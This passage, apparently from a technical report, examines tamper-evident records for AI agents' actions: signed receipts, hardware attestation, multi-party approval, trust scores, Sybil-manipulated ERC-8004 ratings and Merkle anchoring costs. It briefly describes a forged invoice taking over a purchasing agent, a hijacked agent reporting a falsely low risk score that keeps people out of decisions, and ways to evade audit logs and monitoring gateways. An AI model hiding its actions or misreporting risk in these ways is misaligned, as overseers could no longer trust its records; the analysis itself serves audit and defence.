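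Encryption also protects the receipt against the guessing attack on invoice amounts, because a rival supplier can't see the hash of the payment order. Outsiders can still see which service signed an entry and which entries share a token, and anyone can check the bank's signature. But encryption makes it harder for company A to show an auditor a single receipt, because the protocol has no step for opening one without the private key, which opens all of them. Figuera suggests that a later version could also encrypt receipts to a regulator's key.

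A thief who steals the bank's signing key can forge receipts and give them any date. Sello limits the damage by relying on when the log accepted a receipt. If the bank cancels the key on 1 July, company A rejects every receipt signed with it that the log accepted on or after that day, even one dated May. Forgeries that entered the log between the theft and 1 July still pass.

Receipts take little computing time to create and verify. Figuera measured receipts of 467 bytes, which took about 0.45 milliseconds to create and 0.28 milliseconds to verify. Checking in batches was slightly slower, and at that rate company A could verify 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. These are median times on an Apple M2 laptop with a mock log in the same program, so they exclude the delay of sending a receipt to a real public log. A service could answer the agent first and submit the receipt afterwards, so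 that the agent doesn't have to wait.

The bank can still sign a false receipt, and Sello can't detect this if the bank colludes with the hosting company. Figuera's partial defence is to compare receipts from different services. A real purchase might leave receipts at the bank, the supplier and a delivery firm, so a payment that only the bank has recorded would look suspicious. This helps only when an action involves several services and at least one of them is honest. Sello also doesn't solve the separate problem of calls that leave no receipt.

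Figuera states that no service had adopted Sello in 2026 and that none had a reason to. The service bears the cost, while the agent's owner gets most of the benefit. Figuera suggests three possible incentives: a legal duty to issue receipts, payment systems that settle only transactions with receipts, and higher prices for services that provide them. Sello offers a Python kit that adds receipts to a service's tools, but its example uses a mock calendar. Banks already issue statements that an auditor can compare with the agent's log of payments, so receipts would probably add more at the many smaller services that give customers no independent record.

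Figuera also overstates how unusual the design is. The paper's comparison table lists no other system in which the called service signs, but its text describes Signet, an earlier project in which a tool's server signs receipts with its own key. Sello adds to this by encrypting receipts to a separate owner and publishing them in a log that independent witnesses countersign.

### Hardware that signs for the software inside it

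Company A's administrators can normally read and change the memory of any program on its machines, including a gateway that holds a signing key. Some processors offer a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of memory that the chip encrypts and shields from the operating system and the administrators. A gateway inside a TEE can sign records with a key that the operator never sees.

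An outsider then needs evidence that the right gateway is running there. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement identifying the software running on a machine. When the program loads, the chip hashes it and includes the hash in the signed statement. The outsider checks the signature against the chip maker's public keys and compares the hash with that of the program they expected. Remote attestation differs from an attestation of an action, which concerns what an agent did.

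*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) links such a statement to a single answer. A developer wants to prove that a known safety filter checks an agent's answers, without revealing the agent. The filter and the program around it are public, so users can compute the program's expected hash. The private agent enters the TEE as secret data. Each answer comes with a hardware-signed statement containing the program's hash and a hash of the question and answer together. The user can then check that the answer came from an agent running under that filter.

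*TRACE* (2026), short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, is a proposed common format for hardware-backed records of what agents do. The security company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. In August, OPAQUE contributed it to the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. A sample record for a payments agent includes the model, the type of chip, hashes of the measured software and the policy, the sensitivity of the data, the number of tool calls, and a hash of their transcript.

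*cMCP* (2026), an open-source gateway, is the reference implementation of TRACE. It runs inside a TEE, and the hardware's statement at startup includes the policy's hash. The gateway allows, blocks or redacts each tool call, adds its decision to a hash chain, and normally signs a record at the end of the session. Unlike with an ordinary gateway, company A can't replace the rule on payments above 1,000 euros with a laxer one without changing the policy's hash, and it can't edit the log and sign it again.

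Siddique (2026), OPAQUE's chief platform officer, writes in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* that the auditor still has to trust the chip maker, the firmware beneath the TEE and the gateway program itself, and that TRACE's protection assumes an attacker without physical access to the machine. In the TEE.fail attack, researchers used a device costing less than 1,000 dollars on fully updated AMD and Intel systems to extract the keys that sign these statements. This is a serious limit for agent logs because the suspected forger is the operator, who may own the machine. Company A could reduce the risk by renting hardware from a cloud provider, but an auditor would then have to trust the provider not to help the company.

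A TRACE record from cMCP currently covers only what happens at the gateway, such as which tools the agent called and the policy decision on each call. Siddique lists covering the tool server's side as future work. The sample record also includes a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that define the model. If the model runs on another company's servers, the gateway's chip can't measure those weights, so this field is presumably only a statement by the operator or the model's provider.

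An auditor also has to check which platform and mode a record lists before relying on it. If cMCP finds no supported chip, its automatic mode falls back to ordinary software. In "advisory" mode, it logs a policy violation but lets the call proceed, and in "silent" mode it neither logs the violation nor blocks the call.

A program can also change its behaviour after the chip has measured it. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) points out that an agent with valid hardware attestation can silently acquire new tools. By default, cMCP treats a hardware statement as fresh for 24 hours. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* says that attestation at launch is well established, but that continuous attestation of running software is "largely undefined".

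TRACE is still young. The Linux Foundation reported nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but downloads don't show how many organisations rely on the records. The foundation's announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) later learned that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mentions of the coalition. Mboizi (2026) explains in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* that a record can verify the conditions under which an agent ran, but not that its decisions were correct, safe or lawful. If the purchasing agent paid a forged invoice in line with company A's policy, the TRACE record of the payment could still be entirely accurate.

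### Several attesters before one action

A receipt written after a payment can't prevent someone from paying a forged invoice. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) proposes collecting signatures from several independent parties before a consequential action, modelled on how human institutions control powerful people. For example, a doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, and a different authority vouches for each.

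Under the proposal, the agent can plan freely but can't carry out the designated actions itself. It submits each proposed action to a central program, the hub, which returns a random identifier and a list of required attestations. The agent collects these as signed statements from the responsible sources. Each statement includes the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can't reuse an old one or one issued for another action. The hub checks the signatures and applies a fixed rule. If the rule permits the action, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. The hub refuses by default, and it logs its decisions and the signed statements so a third party can repeat the checks.

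In the paper's software example, an agent wants to release new code to customers. One system attests that the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code, another that at least two people approved the change, and a third that a scan found no serious vulnerabilities. For the invoice, company A could require the purchasing system to confirm the order, the warehouse to confirm the delivery and the finance manager to approve the amount. If a forged invoice then took over the agent, the agent could not pay for goods that never arrived unless the attackers also obtained a false statement from the warehouse.

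Each of the three attesters vouches for a different fact, so a forger needs to corrupt only those whose honest answer would block the action. If the order and the approval are genuine and only the delivery is missing, one dishonest warehouse clerk is enough. To protect against a single corrupt attester, several parties would have to confirm the same fact. The attesters may also not be fully independent, even with separate keys. In the software example, the systems for testing, code review and scanning often belong to one company, whose administrators might control all three keys.

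Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the hub can verify who signed a statement but not whether it is true. A fact can also change between the check and the action, and a short expiry time reduces that risk but doesn't eliminate it. An agent could still pursue a harmful goal through a series of steps that each satisfy the rules. Collecting several signatures takes time and engineering work, so Salfeld-Nebgen recommends it for high-stakes actions but not routine ones. The proposal has a proof-of-concept implementation, but the paper reports no trial of how well it stops errors or attacks.

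## What a trust score in a record means

A record of the 4,200-euro payment does not show whether company A's agent deserved to handle the money, even if its signer is trustworthy. Many designs therefore attach a trust score, a number or level meant to indicate how far to rely on an agent or an action. Designers use the term for at least three different measurements, and an auditor who confuses them can mistake a fraudulent payment for a safe one. The score may measure how thoroughly somebody checked the agent's identity, how risky the agent itself considered the action, or how the agent has behaved in the past.

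### Identity, risk and reputation

The trust level in Sharif's Agent Audit Trail runs from L0 to L4 and reflects identity checks. An L0 agent has no cryptographic identity, and an L1 agent has a key pair that nobody else vouches for. At L2, an outside authority has signed the agent's identity document. At L3, the agent and the other party have verified each other. L4 adds continuous monitoring and a check that nobody has revoked the identity. Below L4, the level doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour, so a fraudster's agent can reach L3 by truthfully proving its identity.

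The same format has an optional risk score from 0 to 1, in which the agent estimates an action's risk, so here a high number is bad. The estimate is only as reliable as the agent. A hijacked agent could report a risk of 0.05 for a dangerous action. Sharif lists a high risk score as one reason for an agent to refer a decision to a person, so a false low score could also keep people out of the decision.

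A reputation summarises past conduct, based on logged behaviour or ratings from others. The invented values below show how the three measurements can differ for the same 4,200-euro payment. The reputation value runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral.

| Situation | Identity level | Agent's own risk estimate | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine payment, agent with two clean years | L3 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
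| Routine payment, agent registered yesterday | L3 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Agent with two clean years notices that the supplier's account number has changed | L3 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Forged invoice has taken over the agent with two clean years | L3 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The fraudulent payment has the best numbers in the table because the agent's identity is genuine, its reputation dates from before the takeover, and the attacker dictated the risk estimate.

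The labels add to the confusion. *ATTP* (Sharif, 2026), a protocol for deciding what an agent may do, uses L0 to L4 for bands of a behaviour score from 0 to 100, so its L3 means 60 to 79 points. ATTP puts this level in the agent's signed identity document. A programmer who copies the level into an Agent Audit Trail record will produce a valid record with a false statement about identity checking.

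Hood's *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (2026) numbers identity checks in the opposite direction, with Tier 1 for the best-verified agents, and keeps a separate trust score for behaviour. Hood forbids treating the tier and the score as one, because a Tier 1 agent may score 0.30 after poor conduct while a less verified Tier 2 agent with a good history scores 0.85. Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *ERC-8126* adds a risk score from 0 to 100, based on five kinds of verification. A score of 80 in a log therefore means little unless the record also names the scale and states whether higher is better.

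### Scores from a single issuer

The simplest way to compute a reputation is for one organisation to collect the evidence and apply a formula. In ATTP, a service called the Trust Authority averages five values from 0 to 100. The values reflect whether somebody has verified the agent's code, how many of its actions succeeded, how consistent its behaviour is, how long it has operated, and how few anomalies it has had. An agent with values of 100, 98, 90, 40 and 100 gets a score of 85.6.

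The authority then adjusts the result, adding half a point for each successful action and subtracting 10 for a failed identity check, so twenty successful small payments offset one failed check. To stop agents from climbing levels through trivial actions, Sharif sets waiting periods that total at least 128 days between L0 and L4. Dealings between agents of the same owner earn no bonus. But operators can run their own Trust Authority, which would let company A grade its own agent.

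Hood standardises how an issuer publishes a score and leaves the formula to the issuer. The issuer signs a score from 0 to 1 along with the time of computation, and may also publish the component values. In Hood's example, an agent has 0.95 for identity provenance, 0.80 for attestation of the software it runs, 0.70 for behaviour and 0.85 for compliance. The average is 0.825, but the published score is 0.78. Issuers may weight the components as they like, so an outsider can't reproduce the 0.78 without the formula. Hood recommends that issuers describe their method publicly but doesn't require it.

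Hood compares these issuers to credit bureaus such as Experian, whose formulas are also secret, and invites the bureaus to start scoring agents. Lenders can accept a secret formula partly because they eventually learn which borrowers repaid. Agent scores would need a similar track record to justify a secret formula.

The recommended time limits are also poorly matched. For payments, Hood suggests accepting only scores less than 30 seconds old, but lets issuers wait up to five minutes between refreshes. If an issuer waited the full five minutes each time, the score would be too old for the bank to accept 90% of the time.

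A dishonest issuer, or an intruder with its key, can give any agent any score. Hood acknowledges that the protocol can't prevent this and suggests comparing several issuers and publishing their scores in a transparency log.

### Scores from past dealings

If a reputation depends on ratings from strangers, a fraudster can create many false identities to outvote or out-rate the real ones. This is called a Sybil attack. Averaging the ratings or counting the raters gives no protection where anyone can create a key pair for free.

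*Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol* (Iftode, 2026) derives scores from who has dealt with whom. Each party to TrustChain keeps its own hash chain. When the bank and company B do business, one signs a proposal in its chain and the other signs a matching agreement in its own. Each of these two records adds 0.5 to a link from its signer to the other party, so links to a fraudster's agent grow only when somebody else signs. Records that an agent writes alone, such as those of local tool calls, create no links, so an agent can't raise its score by logging more of its own actions.

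The calculation starts from seeds, which are well-known identities the system trusts from the outset. Each link works like a pipe whose capacity is the link's weight. The maximum flow to an agent is the most water that could reach it from the seeds through all the pipes together. Dividing this by the total capacity of the pipes leaving the seeds gives a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose the bank is the only seed. An honest agent has dealt with companies B and D. A fraudster creates a hundred fake raters that each record 1,000 dealings with the fraudster's own agent. Only one of the fakes has dealt with an honest party, in a single small purchase from company D.

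| From | To | Dealings | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Company B | 60 | 30 |
| Bank | Company D | 40 | 20 |
| Company B | Honest agent | 30 | 15 |
| Company D | Honest agent | 20 | 10 |
| Company D | One fake rater | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each of 100 fake raters | Fraudster's agent | 1,000 | 500 |

To find the maximum flow, a program looks for the shortest route with spare capacity, sends as much as the narrowest pipe allows, subtracts that amount from every pipe on the route, and repeats until no such route is left. The honest agent receives 15 through company B and 10 through company D, for a total of 25. The bank's pipes have a capacity of 50, so the value is 25 / 50 = 0.5.

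The only route to the fraudster's agent runs from the bank through company D and the one connected fake. The narrowest pipe on that route carries 0.5, so the agent's score is 0.5 / 50 = 0.01. The other 99 fakes have a very large combined capacity towards the fraudster's agent, but no water reaches them, so adding another thousand fakes would not change the score. To match the honest agent, the fraudster's group would need about fifty real dealings with honest companies, and some would have to be with company B, because company D receives only 20 from the bank.

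Iftode also allows random walks in place of maximum flow. A program starts 10,000 walks at the seeds. After each step, a walk continues with 85% probability, and it is more likely to follow links with more weight. An agent's value is how often the walks visit it. With the dealings in the table, about 4,600 of the 10,000 walks would reach the honest agent and about 140 would reach the fraudster's. Random walks suit sparse networks better, according to Iftode, but the results vary slightly from run to run.

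The final score is less convincing than the flow calculation. Iftode multiplies three factors: connectivity, which is the flow or walk value divided by 3; integrity, the share of the agent's own chain that passes verification; and diversity, the number of distinct partners divided by 5. Connectivity and diversity can't exceed 1. But the flow value is already at most 1, so dividing it by 3 means only a seed can score above one third. Iftode presumably meant to divide a count of separate routes by 3.

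The fake raters also count as partners, so the fraudster's agent gets full marks for diversity, while the honest agent gets 0.4 for its two real partners. With intact chains, the final scores are about 0.003 for the fraudster's agent and 0.067 for the honest agent. The honest agent's score is now twenty times higher instead of fifty.

Two further limits matter more for an audit. The links count every dealing, good or bad, so a supplier that delivered broken goods twenty times earns the same weight as one that delivered good ones twenty times. The score also depends on the seeds. An honest newcomer scores zero until somebody connected to a seed deals with it, and an attacker who takes over a seed can pass trust to any number of fake identities. Without seeds, the score is just the integrity factor, which is 1 for an empty chain, so a new identity would have a perfect score. Iftode restricts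 that mode to closed groups whose members have already been authenticated.

### ERC-8004, a public test of agent reputation

The best evidence on how open ratings work in practice comes from ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on Ethereum, a public blockchain, and compatible networks. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a token that its owner can sell and a link to a file describing its services. The reputation registry stores feedback, and the validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. Tasks with higher stakes are meant to get stronger security, across a range from ordering a pizza to medical diagnosis.

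The standard went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and on two cheaper networks, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and reputation entry on the three networks up to 13 May. They found no validation registry in operation, so the study covers only the identity and reputation registries.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
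|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Valid file with a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once it is removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
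| Median cost of one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a file. One description of a trading agent appeared in 49,187 registrations, almost all on BNB Smart Chain. The paper's abstract calls the services in the second row of figures "live", but the method counts services declared in a file without testing whether they respond. The share of working agents may therefore be even lower.

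A more basic problem than fraud is that the feedback numbers measure different things. A reviewer submits a number and up to two labels, and the standard sets no common scale. Some reviewers on Base entered an agent's revenue in dollars, typically around 1,600, in the same field that others used for ratings out of 100. Even under the label "review", some reviewers on Ethereum rated out of 5 and others out of 100.

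The registry's summary function returns a plain average, so one extreme rating can move it to any value. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a single rating of (*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm* changes the average to *τ*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000, which the registry would accept, would reduce the average to zero.

Capping each rating at 100 slows an attack, but the attack is still cheap. Raising the average of *n* ratings from *m* to *τ* then takes *n*(*τ* − *m*) / (100 − *τ*) perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four perfect ratings to reach 90, which would cost about one cent on Base. The median agent on each network needed one.

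Reviewers hardly ever showed that they had used the agent. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each network had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment used by x402, a protocol for small automatic payments between programs. The few proofs of payment that reviewers declared did not make their feedback more reliable, because nobody checks them. Flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the Base feedback with such a proof, the same share as for feedback without any evidence.

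Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybils by tracing each reviewer's wallet back to the wallet that first sent it money, and flagged reviewers with a common source. This method can flag honest people, because a cryptocurrency exchange may pay thousands of unrelated customers from one wallet, and the paper describes no step to exclude exchange wallets. The percentages of flagged reviewers are therefore best read as estimates of shared funding, including innocent cases.

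The reviewers' behaviour is harder to explain away. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers who shared a funder wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents. These records made up roughly three quarters of all feedback on that chain, and 73% of them gave a score of exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. The common-funder rule excludes contracts as funders, so it can miss groups like this one.

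Not all of this activity was meant to raise scores. Among agents that kept some feedback after the removal, the flagged ratings had raised the median score on Ethereum by 11 points but lowered it on BNB Smart Chain by 9. Xiong and colleagues think much of the activity was automated seeding of the registries. They did not measure whether anyone lost money by relying on the scores, but there was little money to lose, since the median Base agent with traceable payments had received 70 cents.

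A second study, OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, supports this. It examined Ethereum up to 9 June and found that about 95% of agents were inactive and that agents rarely rated each other. More active agents had better reputations, but OB-David suspects this is only because they had more chances to receive feedback. People replying to the study objected that most cooperation between agents happens off the blockchain, so the data may show only a fraction of it. That is a fair objection to the claim that no trust network exists, but a bank that consults the registry sees only the same data.

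TrustAgent's *Most ERC-8004 reputation is manufactured* reports 374,082 feedback records on Base, a larger and presumably later count. Three quarters of them are about a single agent and came from 62 addresses. This is a small project's own count, so it deserves less weight than the study of three networks.

### Proposed repairs

ERC-8004's designers warn in the specification that unfiltered averages are open to Sybil attacks, and they expect readers or outside services to choose which reviewers to count. They never offered the plain average as a finished trust score. Xiong and colleagues reply that the services for rating the reviewers don't yet exist. They reported their findings to the Ethereum team and revised the paper after the team's response, but they mention no resulting change to the standard.

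Xiong and colleagues recommend a fixed scale for each label, a median instead of an average, a limit on each reviewer's influence, and a link from every rating to a verified payment or task. A median would keep a single extreme rating from distorting the score, but it fails once about half the ratings are false. On BNB Smart Chain and Base, more than nine tenths of ratings came from flagged reviewers. Verified payments would help more, though a fraudster could pay their own agent from a second wallet and lose only the fees. Xiong and colleagues also suggest grouping reviewers by funder and requiring a deposit that reviewers lose if someone successfully disputes their rating. Combining verified payments with TrustChain's approach, in which dealings among fake identities count for little, seems more promising than either alone.

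*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes linking an agent's registrations on different networks, so that a penalty on one carries over to the others. Xiong and colleagues found no correlation between the scores of 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. Sharing scores across networks before making them reliable would spread manipulation from the weakest network to the others. An operator could also avoid a bad record by registering a new agent from a new wallet.

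In the discussion thread for the *ERC-8004* standard, the developers of a validation service describe a system that publishes a result only after a 24-hour challenge period. That delay could suit a large computation whose result somebody can check, but not an invoice due in an hour. A critic in the same thread points out that an agent sold as a token may not perform the same for its new owner. The feedback is attached to the token's number, so a buyer would presumably acquire the seller's reputation too.

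### Keeping the score or the evidence

A blockchain preserves a bought rating just as well as an honest one. If company A spends a quarter of a cent on a fake review of its purchasing agent, the review will have a valid signature, a reliable date and a permanent place on the ledger. An auditor can conclude that a certain wallet submitted a score of 100 on a certain day, but not that anybody was satisfied with the agent. Anchoring a score can even make it more misleading if people take its permanence for a sign of quality.

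Storing the evidence behind a score lets others correct the score later. Xiong and colleagues could remove the suspicious ratings and recompute the rest only because ERC-8004 keeps individual feedback records, not just averages. Evidence also helps when an agent changes. If company A replaced the model behind its agent last week, a reader with dated records of each software version can ignore the older ones, whereas a score of 0.90 combines records from both versions.

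Evidence takes more space than a score, however, and a full list of dealings lets competitors see who supplies whom. Somebody also has to keep the evidence available. ERC-8004 puts a rating's number and labels on the blockchain but leaves any supporting file elsewhere, where it may disappear.

The score still belongs in the record, because an auditor may need to judge whether the bank acted reasonably with what it knew. A score recomputed a year later can differ for innocent reasons. TrustChain participants, for instance, compute scores from whatever records they hold at the time. For the invoice payment, the bank could record the reputation score it relied on, 0.78, along with the scale, issuer, formula version and time of calculation. It could also record a Merkle root of the evidence and keep the evidence private until a dispute.

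The auditor could then repeat the calculation, or apply a better formula if some raters later turned out to be fake. The result would still depend on the quality of the evidence. Four hundred payment receipts signed by banks would support a reputation far better than four hundred reviews from wallets that anyone could have created.

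## How records are batched and anchored on a ledger

Company A can rewrite its record of the 4,200-euro payment until a hash of that record leaves the company. Most designs therefore group records into batches, send one hash per batch to a ledger, and keep the records elsewhere.

### Why the records stay off the ledger

Ethereum measures work in units called gas, which users pay for in ether, the network's currency. Writing 32 bytes to a new storage slot costs 22,100 gas, according to CoinLab's *Ethereum gas fees explained*. A record in the Agent Flight Recorder by Bindschaedler and colleagues takes 512 bytes, which would fill sixteen slots.

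Sie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticating IoT Data on Ethereum after Pectra and Fusaka*, measured several cheaper options for anchoring records from farm sensors. The results should also apply to agent records, because storing a 32-byte hash costs the same whatever data it came from. The dollar amounts below use CoinLab's gas and ether prices for 26 November 2026.

| What company A puts on Ethereum | Gas per record | Cost of 100,000 records |
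|---|---|---|
| The complete 512-byte record | About 354,000 for storage alone | $3,710 |
| One hash per record, each in its own slot | 22,780 | $239 |
| All hashes, sent in batches of 500, with only the root in storage | 1,319 | $14 |
| Only the root of each batch of 500 | 91 | $0.95 |

Speed is another obstacle. Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, and at the default limit of 60 million gas, a block could hold about 170 complete records if nobody else used the network. Each record would cost about four cents, so secrecy is probably a stronger reason than cost to keep complete records off the chain. Anyone can read a public blockchain and nobody can delete an entry from it, so company A would permanently publish its suppliers, prices and account numbers. Encryption would hide them only as long as the key stayed secret.

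Publishing every hash costs about fourteen times as much as publishing only the root, but it lets outsiders count the records. If company A publishes only the root, it can later withhold a record from the batch, and an auditor can't tell from the ledger that the record exists. If the records have sequence numbers, the company could publish the last record's number beside the root, which would be cheaper than publishing every hash.

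Ethereum users can also buy temporary storage space, called blobs. Sie and colleagues estimate that storing hashes in a blob would cost about 20 gas per record, but the network keeps a blob's contents for only about 18 days. After that, outsiders can count the records only if somebody has archived the hashes.

### From 100 records to one published hash

After every 100 records the Flight Recorder closes the batch, which Bindschaedler and colleagues call an epoch, and computes its Merkle root, *M_t*. It then links the batch to the previous one:

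*R_t* = H(*M_t* ∥ *R_{t−1}*)

Here H is the hash function and *t* is the batch number. The first batch has no predecessor, so the software uses 32 zero bytes instead. Only *R_t* and a pointer to the previous value go to a smart contract on the blockchain. The contract stores them with the sender's address, the batch number and the time of the block.

The toy rule from the payment example can also link each batch to the previous one. The payments of 40, 90, 60 and 20 dollars had a Merkle root of 23. Combining 23 with a starting value of 0 gives 23 × 7 + 0 = 161, which leaves 64, so the company publishes 64. If the next four payments have a root of 30, combining 30 with 64 gives 30 × 7 + 64 = 274, which leaves 80, so the company publishes 80. If the company later changes the payment of 90 to 9, the first root becomes 38, and recalculating the two published values gives 72 and 88 instead of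 64 and 80. An auditor who recorded only the newest value, 80, can detect the change in the older batch. The same check reveals a missing batch.

Suppose the invoice payment is record 61 in a batch of 100. To prove that it belongs to the batch, company A gives the auditor one helper hash for each level of the tree. The auditor hashes the record and combines the result with the helper hashes in order.

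| Step | The helper hash covers | The combined hash covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record 62 | Records 61–62 |
| 2 | Records 63–64 | Records 61–64 |
| 3 | Records 57–60 | Records 57–64 |
| 4 | Records 49–56 | Records 49–64 |
| 5 | Records 33–48 | Records 33–64 |
| 6 | Records 1–32 | Records 1–64 |
| 7 | Records 65–100 | Records 1–100 |

The proof contains seven 32-byte hashes, for a total of 224 bytes. The position of record 61 determines whether each helper hash goes on the left or the right. After step 7, the auditor has *M_t*. The auditor then combines it with *R_{t−1}* from the previous anchor and compares the result with the *R_t* on the ledger.

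### Two mistakes in building the tree

If a tree hashes records the same way it hashes pairs of hashes, a forger can pass off an inner value as a record. In the toy tree, the root of 23 came from the inner values 79 and 52. A batch of only two payments, for 79 and 52 dollars, would have the same root. A forger could therefore supply 52 as the only helper and appear to prove a 79-dollar payment that never happened.

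In a real tree, the false record would be two hashes joined end to end. The usual defence is to add a different byte to the front of records and pairs of hashes before hashing them, such as 0 for a record and 1 for a pair. A record then can't have the same hash as a pair unless someone finds a collision.

Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the bottom row of their tree as SHA-256 hashes of events and the rows above as hashes of ordered pairs. They mention no prefix to distinguish the two. Two joined hashes would almost never form a valid event in their format, so an attempt to pass them off as one would probably fail, but only if the checking software also tests the record's format.

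The other mistake is in how the Flight Recorder handles batches that don't fill the tree. It repeats the last entry to fill the empty places, which it has to do in every batch of 100 because a full tree has 64 or 128 places. Suppose an agent pays 40, 90 and 60 dollars. The software fills the fourth place with another 60 and gets a root of 63. An agent that paid 60 dollars twice would produce the same root, so an auditor can't tell from a proof alone whether there was one 60-dollar payment or two.

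Publishing the number of records along with the root removes the ambiguity. Sequence numbers also help if the auditor checks the numbers, because two real payments would have different numbers and therefore different hashes.

### How much the Flight Recorder slows an agent down

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the recorder mainly on artificial logs. A program generated up to 10,000 tool calls of eight types, about 15% of them overlapping. They repeated the test 30 times on one computer. They switched on one layer of protection at a time.

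| Layers switched on | Median time per event | 99% of events took less than | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text log | 20.3 µs | 0.03 ms | 272 |
| Structured records | 6.0 µs | 0.01 ms | 476 |
| And a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 0.08 ms | 477 |
| And Merkle batches of 100 | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
| And anchoring | 47.6 µs | 30 ms | 512 |

The complete system uses about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. The paper describes these totals as added overhead, but plain logging already took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the system added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Every hundredth event takes much longer, at 30 milliseconds, because the recorder builds the tree and signs a transaction for the blockchain. That figure excludes the time to send the transaction, which a live system would do in the background.

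The researchers also replayed five sessions of SWE-agent, a coding agent, on tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. The full system added about 14 microseconds to a median of 2.4. These sessions contained only 38 events, with no approvals or delegations, so they are limited evidence about a purchasing agent. Still, even a delay ten times longer would hardly matter.

### What the 100% detection rates show

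Bindschaedler and colleagues tested tampering by changing a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two, and running the checking software after each change. The software raised no false alarms on untouched logs.

| Tampering | Structured records only | With hash chain | With Merkle batches | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
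| Reorder events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equivocate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The paper doesn't specify whether the simulated forger recomputed the later hashes after a change, but the results imply that it did not. With only the hash chain, the software caught nine of ten edits and missed the edit to the final event. A forger who recomputed every later link, as in the payment example, would have escaped detection all ten times.

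The Merkle results have the same weakness. The software compared each event with the hashes the recorder saved when it closed the batch. Without anchoring, those hashes stay on the operator's machine, so the operator can rebuild the tree and replace them. The 100% in that column is therefore evidence that the software detects accidental damage or a careless edit, but not that it protects against a dishonest operator.

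In the equivocation test, which comes closer to a careful forgery, a second recorder wrote a version of the log that differed from a certain point on but had consistent hashes throughout. Without anchoring, nothing in either version revealed the fraud. When the software compared the second version with the roots on the blockchain, it found a mismatch at all ten positions.

The 100% result mostly confirms that the code works, because changing any record changes the root unless the forger finds a SHA-256 collision. The experiment also didn't test storing the roots with a timestamping service or another outside party, so it doesn't show that a blockchain works better than those options.

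### The price of a shorter exposure window

The exposure window is the time between an action and its anchoring, when the operator can still change the record unnoticed. Smaller batches shorten the window but need more anchors. To find the cost of one anchor, Bindschaedler and colleagues sent 100 transactions to the test network of Base. Base is a layer-2 network, which processes transactions itself and settles them on Ethereum at a lower price. An anchor used 91,800 gas on average. The total cost is:

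cost = number of anchors × gas per anchor × gas price × ether price

For 100,000 events in batches of 100, the operator needs 1,000 anchors, which use 91.8 million gas. The paper assumes a gas price of 30 gwei, where a gwei is a billionth of an ether, and an ether price of $2,500. The anchors then cost 2.754 ether, or $6,885. At the 0.01 gwei assumed for a layer-2 network, they cost $2.30.

Fees on Ethereum are now far lower. CoinLab found a median gas price of 0.062 gwei on 26 November 2026, when ether stood at $1,692. The same 1,000 anchors would have cost $9.63 at that gas price, or 78 cents at Base's minimum of 0.005 gwei. The table assumes one event per second.

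| Batch size | Exposure window | Ethereum, paper's fees | Ethereum, November 2026 | Layer 2, paper's fees | Base, at its minimum price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $96.30 | $22.95 | $7.77 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $9.63 | $2.30 | $0.78 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | $689 | $0.96 | $0.23 | $0.08 |

Neither layer-2 column shows the full price. Base charges a second fee for publishing transaction data on Ethereum and says this fee is typically the larger of the two, so the 78 cents would probably at least double. Ether also fell to about $1,546 by 4 December, according to the German market report *Ether Kurs*. This lowers all the current figures by about 9%.

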